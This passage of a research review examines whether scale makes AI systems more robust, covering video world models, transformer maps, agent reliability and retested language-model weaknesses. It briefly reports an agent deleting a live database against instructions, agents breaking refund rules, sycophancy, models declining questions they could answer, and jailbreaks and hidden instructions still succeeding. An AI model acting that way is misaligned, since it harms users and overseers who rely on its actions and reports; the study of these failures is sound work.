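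The models seemed to copy the nearest training example instead of applying a law. A model trained only on fast balls, some moving left and some right, sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction. In another test, Kang and colleagues trained a model on red balls and blue squares and then showed it a blue ball. The model turned the ball into a square, and it made this kind of substitution in all 1,400 test cases.

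Results were much better when the model had to combine familiar objects in new ways. Each video in this experiment showed a red ball with four of eight kinds of object, and people judged whether the generated motion looked physically wrong.

| Combinations in training | Parameters | Abnormal videos, familiar combinations | Abnormal videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 456 million | 3% | 67% |
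| 30 | 456 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 456 million | 2% | 10% |
| 60 | 90 million | 3% | 24% |

The number of videos rose tenfold along with the number of combinations, so this table can't separate the effect of volume from that of variety. Kang and colleagues separated them in a smaller experiment. When they left out a range of speeds, the model handled the missing speeds badly. It improved when they put some of those speeds back without increasing the total number of videos.

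The last two rows are some of the best evidence that size can add robustness. The larger network produced less than half as many abnormal videos of new combinations as the smaller one, although the two were almost equal on familiar combinations. However, by a measure of pixel accuracy, the larger network improved more on familiar combinations (1.5 decibels) than on new ones (0.3 decibels).

These models generate all 32 frames of a video together, so their failures can't come from feeding mistakes back in, and eliminating accumulated error would not fix them.

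The networks were also tiny compared with today's video models, but later tests at larger scale suggest the same thing. *CRONOS* (2026) compared versions of Nvidia's Cosmos2.5 with 2 and 14 billion parameters and measured whether their videos stayed physically consistent when the researchers changed the scene. The larger version was no better in consistency or overall quality, though people rated its motion slightly higher. This comparison covers only two sizes of one model family. In *PhysVid* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model that received extra information about the physics of each part of a video scored about 33% higher on physical common sense than a 14-billion-parameter base model.

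Current models also have trouble with elementary physics. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight video models on 40 experiments and measured the results directly, for instance by checking whether a falling ball covers a distance proportional to the square of the time. The best model, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, scored 58 out of 100, while animations that follow the laws of physics scored 97.5 on the physical measurements. Every model scored above 93 on water settling to the same level in connected vessels. On free fall the average was 27, although every video passed an automatic check for visual consistency. These results show that the scale of 2026 models has not been enough to make simulated physics dependable, but the ranking doesn't show the effect of size, because the models come from different developers.

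### Whether drift disappears with scale

Some people who build these systems think accumulated error is mostly a problem for small models. The blog post *On "Error Accumulation" in Causal AR World Models*, by a researcher who worked on several long-video systems, recounts a conversation with the team behind a prominent world model, who had barely thought about the issue because with strong base models and massive compute it "almost seems not to exist". The post adds that the best commercial video models now run much longer before the picture collapses.

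The post gives two reasons why accumulated errors affect language models less than video models. A language model always outputs a valid token, whereas small pixel errors can build up into blur and broken shapes. Language models are also trained on so much strange and faulty text that their own mistakes differ less from their training data. The second reason suggests that a video model trained on enough data would become similarly tolerant of its own mistakes. In the formula above, scale would then reduce $a$ as well as $\delta$.

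This is plausible, but the evidence is anecdotal. The team is unnamed, and commercial models differ from small research models in more than size. The author also noticed that one system drifted less when the prompt matched something common in its training data, such as a walk through a city. That observation fits Hansen and Wang's explanation at least as well as it fits an explanation based on size.

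Models with billions of parameters still drift in published tests. *Clean Forcing* (2026) tested a 5-billion-parameter world model with a controllable camera and a 2-billion-parameter driving simulator. Both deteriorated over long simulations, although the first was stable when the camera stayed still. A correction to the training reduced the drift by 48% and 60%, respectively. It also reduced motion in the driving simulator by 17%, which may explain part of the improvement there, since errors are less likely when a scene changes less.

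Many such corrections expose a model to imperfect input during training. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) describes two common ones. Diffusion forcing adds varying amounts of noise to the training frames, and self-forcing makes the model continue from its own output. According to the blog post, self-forcing usually trains on simulations of only about five seconds, and most versions collapse after about a dozen seconds. *LongForcing* (2026) explains that this happens because training on short simulations gives the model no information about failures that first appear later.

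Another approach is to reward good long simulations. In *Persistent Robot World Models*, Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues (2026) had a robot simulator generate several futures from the same point and reinforced the most accurate. The trained simulator beat the strongest earlier method in 98% of paired comparisons, and people preferred it 80% of the time in a blind test. *WALL-SS* (2026) combines training on self-generated input with a compressed memory of distant events, and produces coherent, minute-long robot simulations.

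The benefit of a training method can also depend on scale. *RoboJEPA* (2026) compared two ways to finish training a robot world model on the same data. In one, the model predicted two steps ahead from its own output, and in the other, ten. The ten-step method used several times as much compute per update and gave worse results on small budgets. Above about $5\times10^{20}$ operations it gave better results, and its advantage persisted as compute grew. It also used some higher-resolution video, so the longer predictions may not explain all of the advantage. A forecaster who extrapolated from the two-step models would have been too pessimistic about large budgets, but more compute would not have produced the improvement without the change in method.

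No existing study establishes how much scaling alone reduces drift. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) notes that researchers don't measure drift in a standard way. To find out, researchers would have to train models of several sizes on the same video with the same method and measure how fast each model's errors grow.

### Hidden maps inside language models

A transformer that only predicts text may also hold a model of the world, such as a map it has never seen. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) tested this with taxi routes in Manhattan. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "south-west". The transformers learned to predict the next turn, and nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal.

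Legal moves can be weak evidence of understanding. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 spaces tall, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time without using any information about the board, because the columns are almost never full.

Vafa and colleagues therefore used two stricter tests. In the compression test, two routes lead to the same corner with the same destination, so the model should accept the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the routes lead to different situations, and if a continuation is legal after only one route, the model should accept it only after that route. They also sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one to force a detour.

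| Training routes | Shortest paths | Shortest paths with varied traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of routes | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Model parameters | 89 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Compression score (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction score (recall) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| With detours at 1% of turns | 69% | 52% | 99% |
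| With detours at 10% of turns | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| With detours at 75% of turns | 0% | 0% | 74% |

All three models appeared equally capable until they had to take detours. The second had about 17 times the parameters of the first and more than ten times the data, but handled detours no better. The model trained on random walks did better, probably because random walks take a taxi through situations that an efficient route avoids. Similarly, in the board game Othello, a model trained on synthetic games coped with unexpected moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

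Larger chatbots gave mixed results on seating puzzles. From the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to the 70-billion one, the distinction score rose from 0.23 to 0.57, but the compression score rose only from 0.18 to 0.25, which could be due to chance. The larger of two Qwen 1.5 models had a better compression score than the smaller one, but not a better distinction score.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It contained impossible streets, some of which would need flyovers, and they concluded that the model was far from having recovered the real map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) reached a different conclusion in *World Modeling in Transformers* after examining the same model's internal activity, from which they could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. When they overwrote the encoded position with that of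 another intersection, the model usually chose the correct turn for the new intersection.

On this account, the model has a good map but sometimes misidentifies its position on it. It stores about 4,500 intersections in overlapping form, and when the signal for the current position weakens, the model can mistake another intersection for it. This happens mostly late in a route that is still far from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test that produced the strange map. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The original diagnosis still seems right for the models trained on shortest paths, in which the same method could reliably identify fewer than a fifth of the intersections.

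A network trained on random walks, with as many layers as the 1.5-billion-parameter one but about a quarter of the width, navigated better. It completed 96.7% of routes without an illegal turn, compared with 91.5% for the larger network, and succeeded on 77.5% of routes with hostile detours, compared with 63.1%. The larger network had an internal map that was about as good, but lost track of its position three times as often.

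## Agent reliability and known weaknesses across successive releases

In 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it. Rabanser and colleagues cite it as one of several agents that seemed capable in testing but failed in use. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026 to find out whether newer agents are more reliable. Accuracy rose steadily, but reliability improved only slightly. Progress on well-known weaknesses looks much faster. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated 50 published experiments on newer models and found that most of the reported effects had shrunk or disappeared.

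### How the agents were tested

Rabanser and colleagues used two sets of tasks. The first was 165 questions from GAIA that call for web browsing, reading files or running code, each with one short right answer. People typically get more than 90% of them right. The second was the airline part of τ-bench, where the agent works in customer service, changing bookings and issuing refunds for a simulated customer. It succeeds only if the airline's database ends up in the right state. The researchers used 26 of the original 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys.

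Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers then ran the tasks again under three kinds of change.

| What changed | How the researchers changed it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The request | GPT-4o rewrote it in the style of a casual user | Typos, abbreviations and missing capitals |
| The tools | The test software made 20% of tool calls go wrong at first | A search times out |
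| The interface | The researchers renamed fields and reformatted data | A departure time of 14:00:00 becomes 2:00 PM |

After finishing a task, each agent rated its confidence in the result from 0 to 100. GPT-4o checked the records of each agent's work for rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check.

### Which kinds of reliability improved

| Dimension | What it covers | Change in newer models |
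|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same result on every attempt | Little improvement, and still low in all models |
| Consistency | Same actions and similar cost | Similar kinds of action, but in a varying order and at a varying cost |
| Robustness | Tool faults and changed interfaces | Most models were already close to the maximum |
| Robustness | Reworded requests | Modest improvement, with large differences between models |
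| Predictability | Calibration | Noticeable improvement, especially in Claude models |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Better on airline tasks, flat or worse on GAIA |
| Safety | Following rules | Far fewer violations |

Discrimination is an agent's ability to give higher confidence to the tasks it completes than to the ones it fails. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and completes 70% of them is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. A user knows how many of its results are wrong but can't tell which ones to check.

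Calibration improved unevenly. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.5's confidence matched its results well, and Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident. On the airline tasks, every agent was severely overconfident, and only the newer Claude models had modestly improved. Discrimination on those tasks also improved from a low level. Sending the least confident cases to staff would have worked somewhat better than choosing cases at random for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, but no better for the other models.

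Errors in a benchmark can make an agent look less reliable than it is. When Rabanser and colleagues compared all 50 airline tasks with the 26 verified ones, calibration was the measure that improved most on the verified set. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that completes a task correctly and reports high confidence looks overconfident. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve on the verified tasks, so faulty answer keys don't explain the weak results on those two measures.

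Rewording lowered accuracy more on GAIA than on the airline tasks, where most of the leading models lost little. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, so a slightly different reading of a request usually leads to the same booking. On the open web, a different reading can lead to different searches and pages. The overall results also show moderate gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on GAIA.

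Newer agents broke far fewer rules, and the most capable model from each developer generally broke the fewest. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in every model. Severe violations were rare, but 130 conversations per agent (five runs of 26 tasks) are too few to measure rare events well. An agent with no severe violations in that many independent conversations could still commit one in about 2% of conversations, and runs of the same task are not fully independent. Aviation regulators, by comparison, set a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

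### Why larger models were often less consistent

Calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size, but smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues think larger models have more ways to solve a task, which makes their runs differ more. "Size" is approximate because the study groups models by type, counting cheaper and faster versions such as Claude 3 Haiku as small.

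The consistency measure could also explain this pattern, because a weak model can score well on it by failing consistently. Rabanser and colleagues saw signs of this on GAIA, where some models were more consistent on the hardest questions, probably because they nearly always got them wrong.

The models also ran with different amounts of randomness. A setting called temperature controls how freely a model departs from the most probable next token, and at zero it always picks that token. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, but users can't change it on reasoning models. Six of the ten larger models were reasoning models and ran at their default settings, while the smaller models ran at zero. Some of the inconsistency attributed to size may therefore come from temperature. The temperature difference may also have hidden a benefit of reasoning, since reasoning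 models were more reliable overall but not clearly more consistent on the airline tasks.

Some of the variation on GAIA comes from the live web rather than the model. The agents browse pages and search results that can change between two runs of the same question.

### What the overall score leaves out

The study's main chart shows one reliability score per agent, the average of its scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency is itself an average of three parts, so outcome consistency, which measures whether an agent gets the same result every time, counts for only a ninth of the total. If an agent raised its outcome consistency from 0.6 to 0.9 and nothing else changed, its overall score would rise by only about 0.03, though its users would notice a much larger difference.

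Tool faults and changed interfaces make up another two ninths of the score. Most models were already near the maximum on these, so that part could hardly rise. Rabanser and colleagues left safety, where progress was clearest, out of the average because averaging could hide rare but catastrophic failures. That is a good reason, but the omission also makes overall progress look slower. The weighting can't explain the low outcome consistency, however, because the study also reports that measure on its own.

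The fault test was also gentler than a 20% fault rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the test software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time:

$$0.2 \times (0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3) \approx 0.021$$

By this calculation, about 2% of calls return an error to the agent, so about four in five runs of a ten-call task would contain no such error. High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that an agent could cope with a serious outage, and Rabanser and colleagues call for more demanding tests.

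They also found no systematic relation between robustness and question difficulty, and suggest that robustness may depend more on a model's architecture or training than on its reasoning ability. The evidence for this is limited because scores were close to the maximum at every difficulty level, which left little room for them to differ.

Rewording can change a task as well as its style. In one GAIA-style example in the paper, the task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. A casual version names Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city. In a stronger rewording of an airline request, "3 checked bags" becomes three bags in total, so an agent that follows the reworded request correctly could book the wrong service. Because the robustness score can't exceed 1, rewordings that make tasks easier can't fully offset those that make them harder.

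Each set of tasks also used only one scaffold. Another scaffold might check results before acting, or retry differently, and so make the same model more or less reliable as an agent. Rabanser and colleagues plan to test commercial coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex.

In *Key Findings*, Princeton University's web summary of the study, the team concludes that better task performance is "insufficient for building dependable AI agents". In the paper, they write only that it "may not be sufficient". The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because the 15 models differ in training and design as well as size. Rabanser and colleagues list whether reliability emerges with scale as an open question for future research.

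### Whether capability will make separate measures unnecessary

An agent that completes every task on every attempt is perfectly consistent, and it can always report full confidence and be right. Someone could therefore object that reliability needn't be measured separately, because sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway.

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be reliable, but they expect agents to stay well short of perfect accuracy because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Two agents with the same accuracy can still differ in how predictably they fail. An agent that does well on a benchmark can also lose much of its accuracy when someone rewords the requests.

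The reply is convincing for new and difficult work, but less so for a fixed job such as handling a company's refund requests, which don't get harder when benchmarks do. If an agent's average accuracy on refunds rises from 80% to 98%, its minimum possible outcome consistency rises from 0.36 to 0.92, so greater capability does eventually bring consistency at that job. It doesn't guarantee robustness, because an agent with 98% accuracy on ordinary requests could still do badly on reworded ones.

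### Fifty published weaknesses, retested

Queen and Zou, of Stanford University, tested widely cited claims about language models on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. The models ranged from small to large, and some were open while others were proprietary. For each claim they ran the same test on every model, fitted a trend over release dates, and compared the effect expected in September 2026 with the original one:

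$$e = \frac{\text{effect in September 2026}}{\text{effect in the original paper}}$$

A value of 1 means the effect is as strong as ever, and 0 means it has disappeared. Queen and Zou classed a claim as expired if $e$ had fallen to 0.2 or less.

| Verdict | Share of claims | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 44% (22) | Overlooking facts in the middle of a long text; abandoning a right answer when a user objects; fabricating citations; leaking private details from meeting summaries; miscounting letters |
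| Weakened | 34% (17) | Giving in to jailbreaks or malicious instructions; losing track of instructions spread over several turns; inventing names of software packages; hallucinating in niche subjects |
| Persists | 16% (8) | Mostly claims about preferences and judgement |
| Strengthened | 6% (3) | Favouring its own writing when acting as a judge; praising what the user already likes; picking "random" numbers unevenly |

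Several of the weaknesses that no longer apply were failures of robustness, in which a change that shouldn't matter affected the model's behavior. Models found a fact at the start of a report but missed it in the middle, changed a right answer because the user doubted it, or declined to answer more often in Arabic than in English. Others, such as miscounting letters and doing arithmetic badly in unfamiliar number bases, were failures of capability.

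The weakened group contains most of the adversarial failures and some more basic limits. One of these is the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned who someone's mother is may be unable to name the mother's child. Another is difficulty combining two facts to answer a question. Social biases also remain, and models that grade answers still tend to prefer longer ones.

Weaknesses in judgement have lasted longer than most. Three of the ten claims about models as judges, reviewers and raters persisted or strengthened. This also affects reliability research, because studies often use one model to grade another. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4o to check for broken rules.

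A weakness marked "expired" can still cause failures. If the original failure rate was 50%, the claim expires once the trend reaches 10%, which would still be unacceptable in many jobs. The verdict also describes the trend across all the models, so an expired weakness may still be strong in some of them.

Developers can also fix a well-known weakness more easily than an unknown one. Once researchers publish a test that makes chatbots miscount letters, developers can train against it and check whether it worked. If widely cited failures disappear at a high rate, that rate may therefore overstate how quickly models improve on failures that nobody has identified. Because Queen and Zou measured change by release date, their trends combine the effects of larger models with those of better training.

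Most of the claims had weakened or expired within 15 months of publication, and many papers describe models that are already old when the papers appear. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 published comparative studies of language models and found that the models tested had a median age of 474 days at online publication. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) gives the example of an April 2026 article which reported that doctoral students did better than generative AI on long-answer questions, but had tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

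### How weaknesses can fade while agents stay inconsistent

The fading of old weaknesses doesn't necessarily conflict with the small reliability gains that Rabanser and colleagues found, because Queen and Zou measured something different. Most of the weaknesses they retested can appear in a single answer or short conversation, whereas a reliable agent has to get many steps right in a row on every attempt.

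Suppose a weakness spoils half of a model's answers, and an agent needs 20 good answers in a row to finish a task. If the errors are independent and the agent can't repair them, it will finish about one task in a million.

| Share of single answers spoiled | Remaining effect, $e$ | Runs of 20 steps that succeed | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.0001% | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.1 | 36% | 0.08 |
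| 0.5% | 0.01 | 90% | 0.65 |
| 0.05% | 0.001 | 99% | 0.96 |

In the second row, the weakness has expired by Queen and Zou's definition, but the agent still fails almost two thirds of the time. Its consistency has also fallen sharply, because an agent that always failed now sometimes succeeds. Two further tenfold reductions in the error rate make it both accurate and consistent. Low consistency in recent agents could therefore be a stage on the way to dependable performance. The example doesn't prove this is happening, and real agents can repair some of their errors. To find out, researchers would need to track each task's success rate across releases and see whether tasks go from constant failure through erratic results to constant success.

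The studies agree more closely where they measure similar behaviour. Newer agents break fewer rules, and newer models are less likely to leak private details. Both studies also suggest that models can still fail unexpectedly in open-ended work. Rewording still disrupts some agents on GAIA, and Queen and Zou found that models still sometimes lose track of instructions given over several turns.

### Fabricated citations

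How often models fabricate citations depends heavily on what people ask and which model they use. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. When Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, fabricated citations were rare. According to Turner, the rate for today's leading models is at or close to zero.

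Less than a year earlier, Fan and colleagues got a much worse result with deliberately difficult questions. Without web search, more than a third of Claude Opus 4.5's claims about research had a faulty reference. Opus 4.5 is an older model, and the 2023 prompts were easier because they asked for short general reviews. This fits Queen and Zou's finding that hallucination in niche subjects has decreased but not disappeared.

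*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and found a sharp rise in non-existent references after language models came into wide use. A conservative estimate for 2025 is 146,932. The problem was worst in fields that adopted AI quickly, in papers whose wording suggested AI assistance, and among small teams and early-career researchers. Preprint servers and journals caught only a fraction of the errors.

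That total is consistent with the near-zero rate in the newest models because it comes from 2025, when authors were using older systems. It also depends on how many people write with AI and whether they check the result. If models fabricated citations a tenth as often but people used them for twenty times as many references, the number of fabricated citations would double. Forecasts of harm to the scientific record therefore need to account for use as well as error rates.

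### Resistance to malicious instructions

Rabanser and colleagues excluded deliberate attacks from their study, so its robustness scores apply only to accidents and ordinary variation. Queen and Zou retested jailbreaks and malicious instructions hidden in material a model reads. Newer models resist both attacks better than the models tested in the original papers did, but both still sometimes work.

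In two large public competitions, one in 2025 and one in 2026, people tried to make AI agents obey malicious instructions. In both, resistance depended more on a model's family and training than on its capability. Howe and colleagues also found that larger models without safety training were not reliably harder to attack. Liu's *Robustness Over Time* found that neither upgrades nor greater size reliably improved resistance to adversarial inputs in older models, including GPT-3.5 and the Llama family.

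Developers can therefore improve resistance to attacks without waiting for a larger model, but they can also release a more capable model that resists attacks no better than the last. A company that lets an agent read emails from strangers can't judge how safe that is from the agent's mathematics or coding scores. The company needs results from attacks on the particular model it plans to use, and new results after each upgrade.

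## Separating the effect of scale from better algorithms and software

If a shop's customer service assistant invents fewer order numbers after an upgrade, the cause may be a larger model, better training, longer reasoning or a new connection to the shop's order database. Error logs from before and after the upgrade aren't enough to tell which, but three kinds of comparison can narrow it down.

| Comparison | What it isolates | What can confound it |
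|---|---|---|
| One training recipe at several sizes | The effect of more parameters, usually with more training compute | The developer may have trained the small models on a large one's output, or given each size different post-training |
| Similar sizes across generations | Better data, architecture and training methods | The newer model may have trained on much more text, which is also scaling |
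| One model with different scaffolds | Tools, memory, checks and retries | A scaffold may use more inference compute, or suit one model better than another |

The confounds can be large. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on ten times as much text as its same-sized predecessor uses about ten times the training compute, so the improvement isn't purely algorithmic. Scaffold comparisons often mix the effects of better software and extra inference compute. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* makes separate forecasts for basic agents and for agents with optimised scaffolds, tools and prompts. The basic agents also lack extra inference compute, so the gap between the forecasts doesn't isolate the effect of software.

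### Knowledge and guessing

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on facts that a model can't work out by reasoning. The 1,400 questions are sorted into seven tiers of obscurity, based on the weakest of six reference models that answered each one correctly. The reference models range from a half-billion-parameter Qwen to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The easiest tier includes a question about the capital of Norway, and the fifth includes one about when the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded. None of the six could answer the questions in the seventh tier, such as which country contains Tadekho Hill.

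Facts like these take up space in a network. If a founding year could be any of about 500, storing it takes about nine bits, and earlier experiments suggest that a network can store two to four bits per parameter. Li fitted a line to 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. With $N$ as the number of parameters in billions, it is

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.242 + 0.159\,\log_{10} N$$

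The fitted line predicts an accuracy of about 40% for a model with 10 billion parameters, 56% for one with 100 billion, and 72% for one with a trillion. It accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy. Li excluded some models that refused extremely often or that post-training had damaged, and the line would fit less well with them included. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the total number of parameters predicted knowledge better than the number used per token.

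Across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy on questions about obscure facts rose by 0.13 percentage points a month at a given model size, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Accuracy on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, also at a given size, rose by about two points a month. Better training methods therefore made models of a given size much better at science problems without improving their recall of obscure facts, so it is reasonable to credit scale for gains in this kind of knowledge.

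Li also measured guessing separately, using the three hardest tiers to see how often a model that didn't have the right answer gave a wrong one instead of declining. This is close to the hallucination rate. The last column below gives approximate values calculated from his results for each tier.

| What differs | Models | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and refusals |
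|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Gemma 3, 1 billion and 27 billion parameters | 20% and 47% | 97% and 99% |
| Size | Llama 3.1, 8 billion and 70 billion | 39% and 52% | 4% and 7% |
| Generation | Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, both 8 billion | 44% and 39% | 28% and 4% |
| Developer | Llama 3.1 and Ministral, both 8 billion | 39% and 46% | 4% and 94% |

The larger Gemma model had more than twice the factual knowledge of the smaller one but was just as likely to guess. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral's Ministral are the same size, yet one almost always declined to answer and the other almost always guessed. In these comparisons, size had little effect on guessing, while the developer and model generation had a large effect.

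When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini didn't have the right answer, they gave a wrong one 98% to 99% of the time, but GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano did so only 3% to 4% of the time. Li calls this a generational shift in safety calibration, but in his results the full-size GPT-5 was still at about 39%, and the rate rose back to about 91% with GPT-5.5. The rate also depends on the test, since GPT-5's was about twice as high on AA-Omniscience.

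### Why estimated sizes don't help with closed models

The first version of the paper used the close relationship between accuracy and size in open models to estimate the size of models whose size is secret, and put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reproduced the analysis and found two serious problems. The scoring subtracted points for wrong answers, but the code raised any negative tier score to zero, although the paper said it didn't. Also, about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer in the key, often because several researchers or places shared a name.

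Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC take this as a sign that the method is unreliable for closed models, not as a better estimate. In his reply, Li agreed that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". His revised paper drops the penalty and gives a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion. The finding that knowledge at a given model size hasn't improved over time held in every check Sturb and LawrenceC ran, including separate adjustments for each developer and model family.

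Even a narrower range of size estimates would not show whether larger closed models guess less. The estimates depend partly on how readily a model guesses, so comparing them with guessing rates would be partly circular. With no penalty for wrong answers, the method estimates 2.2 trillion parameters for GPT-4.1 and 538 billion for the more cautious Claude Opus 4.7. With a penalty of two points, it estimates 1.3 trillion for GPT-4.1 and 1.5 trillion for Claude Opus 4.7.

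Wrong answers can also indicate whether two releases share the same underlying network, because unrelated models rarely make up the same wrong answer to an obscure question. Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 gave the same wrong answer to eight of the nine questions they both missed, which fits Anthropic's description of 4.1 as a post-training update. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 rarely gave the same wrong answer, which suggests a new training run. If two releases share a network, a difference in robustness between them can't come from parameter count. The number of shared errors is usually small, though, so this evidence is only suggestive.

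### Whether refusals hide knowledge

A model that rarely gives a wrong answer may decline mainly the questions it would get wrong, or it may also decline many that it could answer. On the fifth tier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 77% and declined 15% of the questions. Its successor, Sonnet 4, scored 15% and declined 85%. Li thinks it plausible that Sonnet 4 could still have answered many of the questions it declined, but comparing two different models can't prove it.

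Some models can answer either immediately or after reasoning, which allows a better test because the stored knowledge is the same in both cases.

| Model, on the fifth tier | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning | Wrong without reasoning | Wrong with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 25% | 71% | 1% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34% | 84% | 2% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77% | 48% | 8% | 2% |

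A model can't work out the founding date of a small town by reasoning if it never learned it, so Opus 4.1 must have stored many of the facts it declined to give when it answered immediately. Lucky guesses can't explain the improvement, because they would have produced many more wrong answers. Reasoning might have helped Opus 4.1 recall facts it couldn't produce immediately, in which case it was not withholding them. That explanation doesn't work for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which declined about half the questions after reasoning even though it had answered most of them correctly without reasoning.

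Some models therefore refuse questions they could answer, though these are extreme cases. Li tested 30 models with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2.3 points on average but did not improve it in 12 of the models.

Whether caution is worthwhile depends on how much harm errors do. When Opus 4.1 answered without reasoning, it avoided about five wrong answers per hundred questions but lost about 46 right ones. This is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as a right answer does good. A hospital might accept this for drug doses, but few people would for trivia questions. A developer can thus lower a model's hallucination rate with training that also makes the model less useful, and the resulting drop does not measure the effect of scale.

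### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute a newer model needs to match an older one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score $C$ for each model. They then related the score to training compute $F$:

$$C = k\ln F + b$$

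Here $k$ is the benefit of extra compute, and $b$ is the quality of the algorithms and data. Compute and algorithms have improved together, so a fit to all the models at once would have difficulty separating them. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated $k$ within three generations of Llama models, in each of which Meta used one training recipe at four sizes. The average was 0.168. With $k$ fixed, they found that $b$ had risen by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

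$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The estimate is very uncertain. Using only the Llama 2 models to estimate $k$ gives a factor of 4, and using only the Llama 3.1 models gives 20. The full range is 1 to 50, where 1 would mean no progress.

In the same figures, the best models' capability scores rose by about 0.55 a year. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms alone would have added about 0.3, or a little over half. Their range of 0.1 to 0.5 puts that share anywhere between about a fifth and nine tenths. The estimate of $b$ also includes whatever else training compute doesn't explain. Some of the scores come from models set to reason at length, so part of the apparent algorithmic progress comes from inference compute.

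All of this concerns capability, and robustness may not improve at the same rate. Even two kinds of capability can improve at very different rates, as the results for science problems and obscure facts show. To make a similar estimate for robustness, researchers would need a robustness score that ordinary accuracy doesn't already predict. They would measure it at several sizes of one model family, then find how much compute later generations need to reach the same score.

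For some kinds of robustness, this calculation would have no meaningful answer. Gemma 3 models guessed about as readily at 27 billion parameters as at one billion, so $k$ for abstention in that family is close to zero. The formula divides by $k$, so its result grows without limit as $k$ approaches zero. If better post-training teaches such a model to say "I don't know", no amount of extra compute with the old recipe would have done the same.

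### Algorithms that need scale

The formula also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong but had too little data to test it. An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), looked for gains that depend on scale and judged them negligible.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that developers who kept increasing their compute have improved efficiency by a factor of tens of thousands, while those who worked at smaller scales gained far less. The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the scale and the older model that researchers choose for comparison.

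*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates an extreme case with a simple formula, in which capability $C$ depends on the quality of the algorithm $A$ and on training compute $T$:

$$C = \min(A, T)\cdot T$$

An algorithm helps only to the extent that there is enough compute to use it. The table shows the results for two algorithms and two compute budgets, in arbitrary units.

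| | Compute of 10 | Compute of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm, quality 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| New algorithm, quality 100 | 100 | 10,000 |

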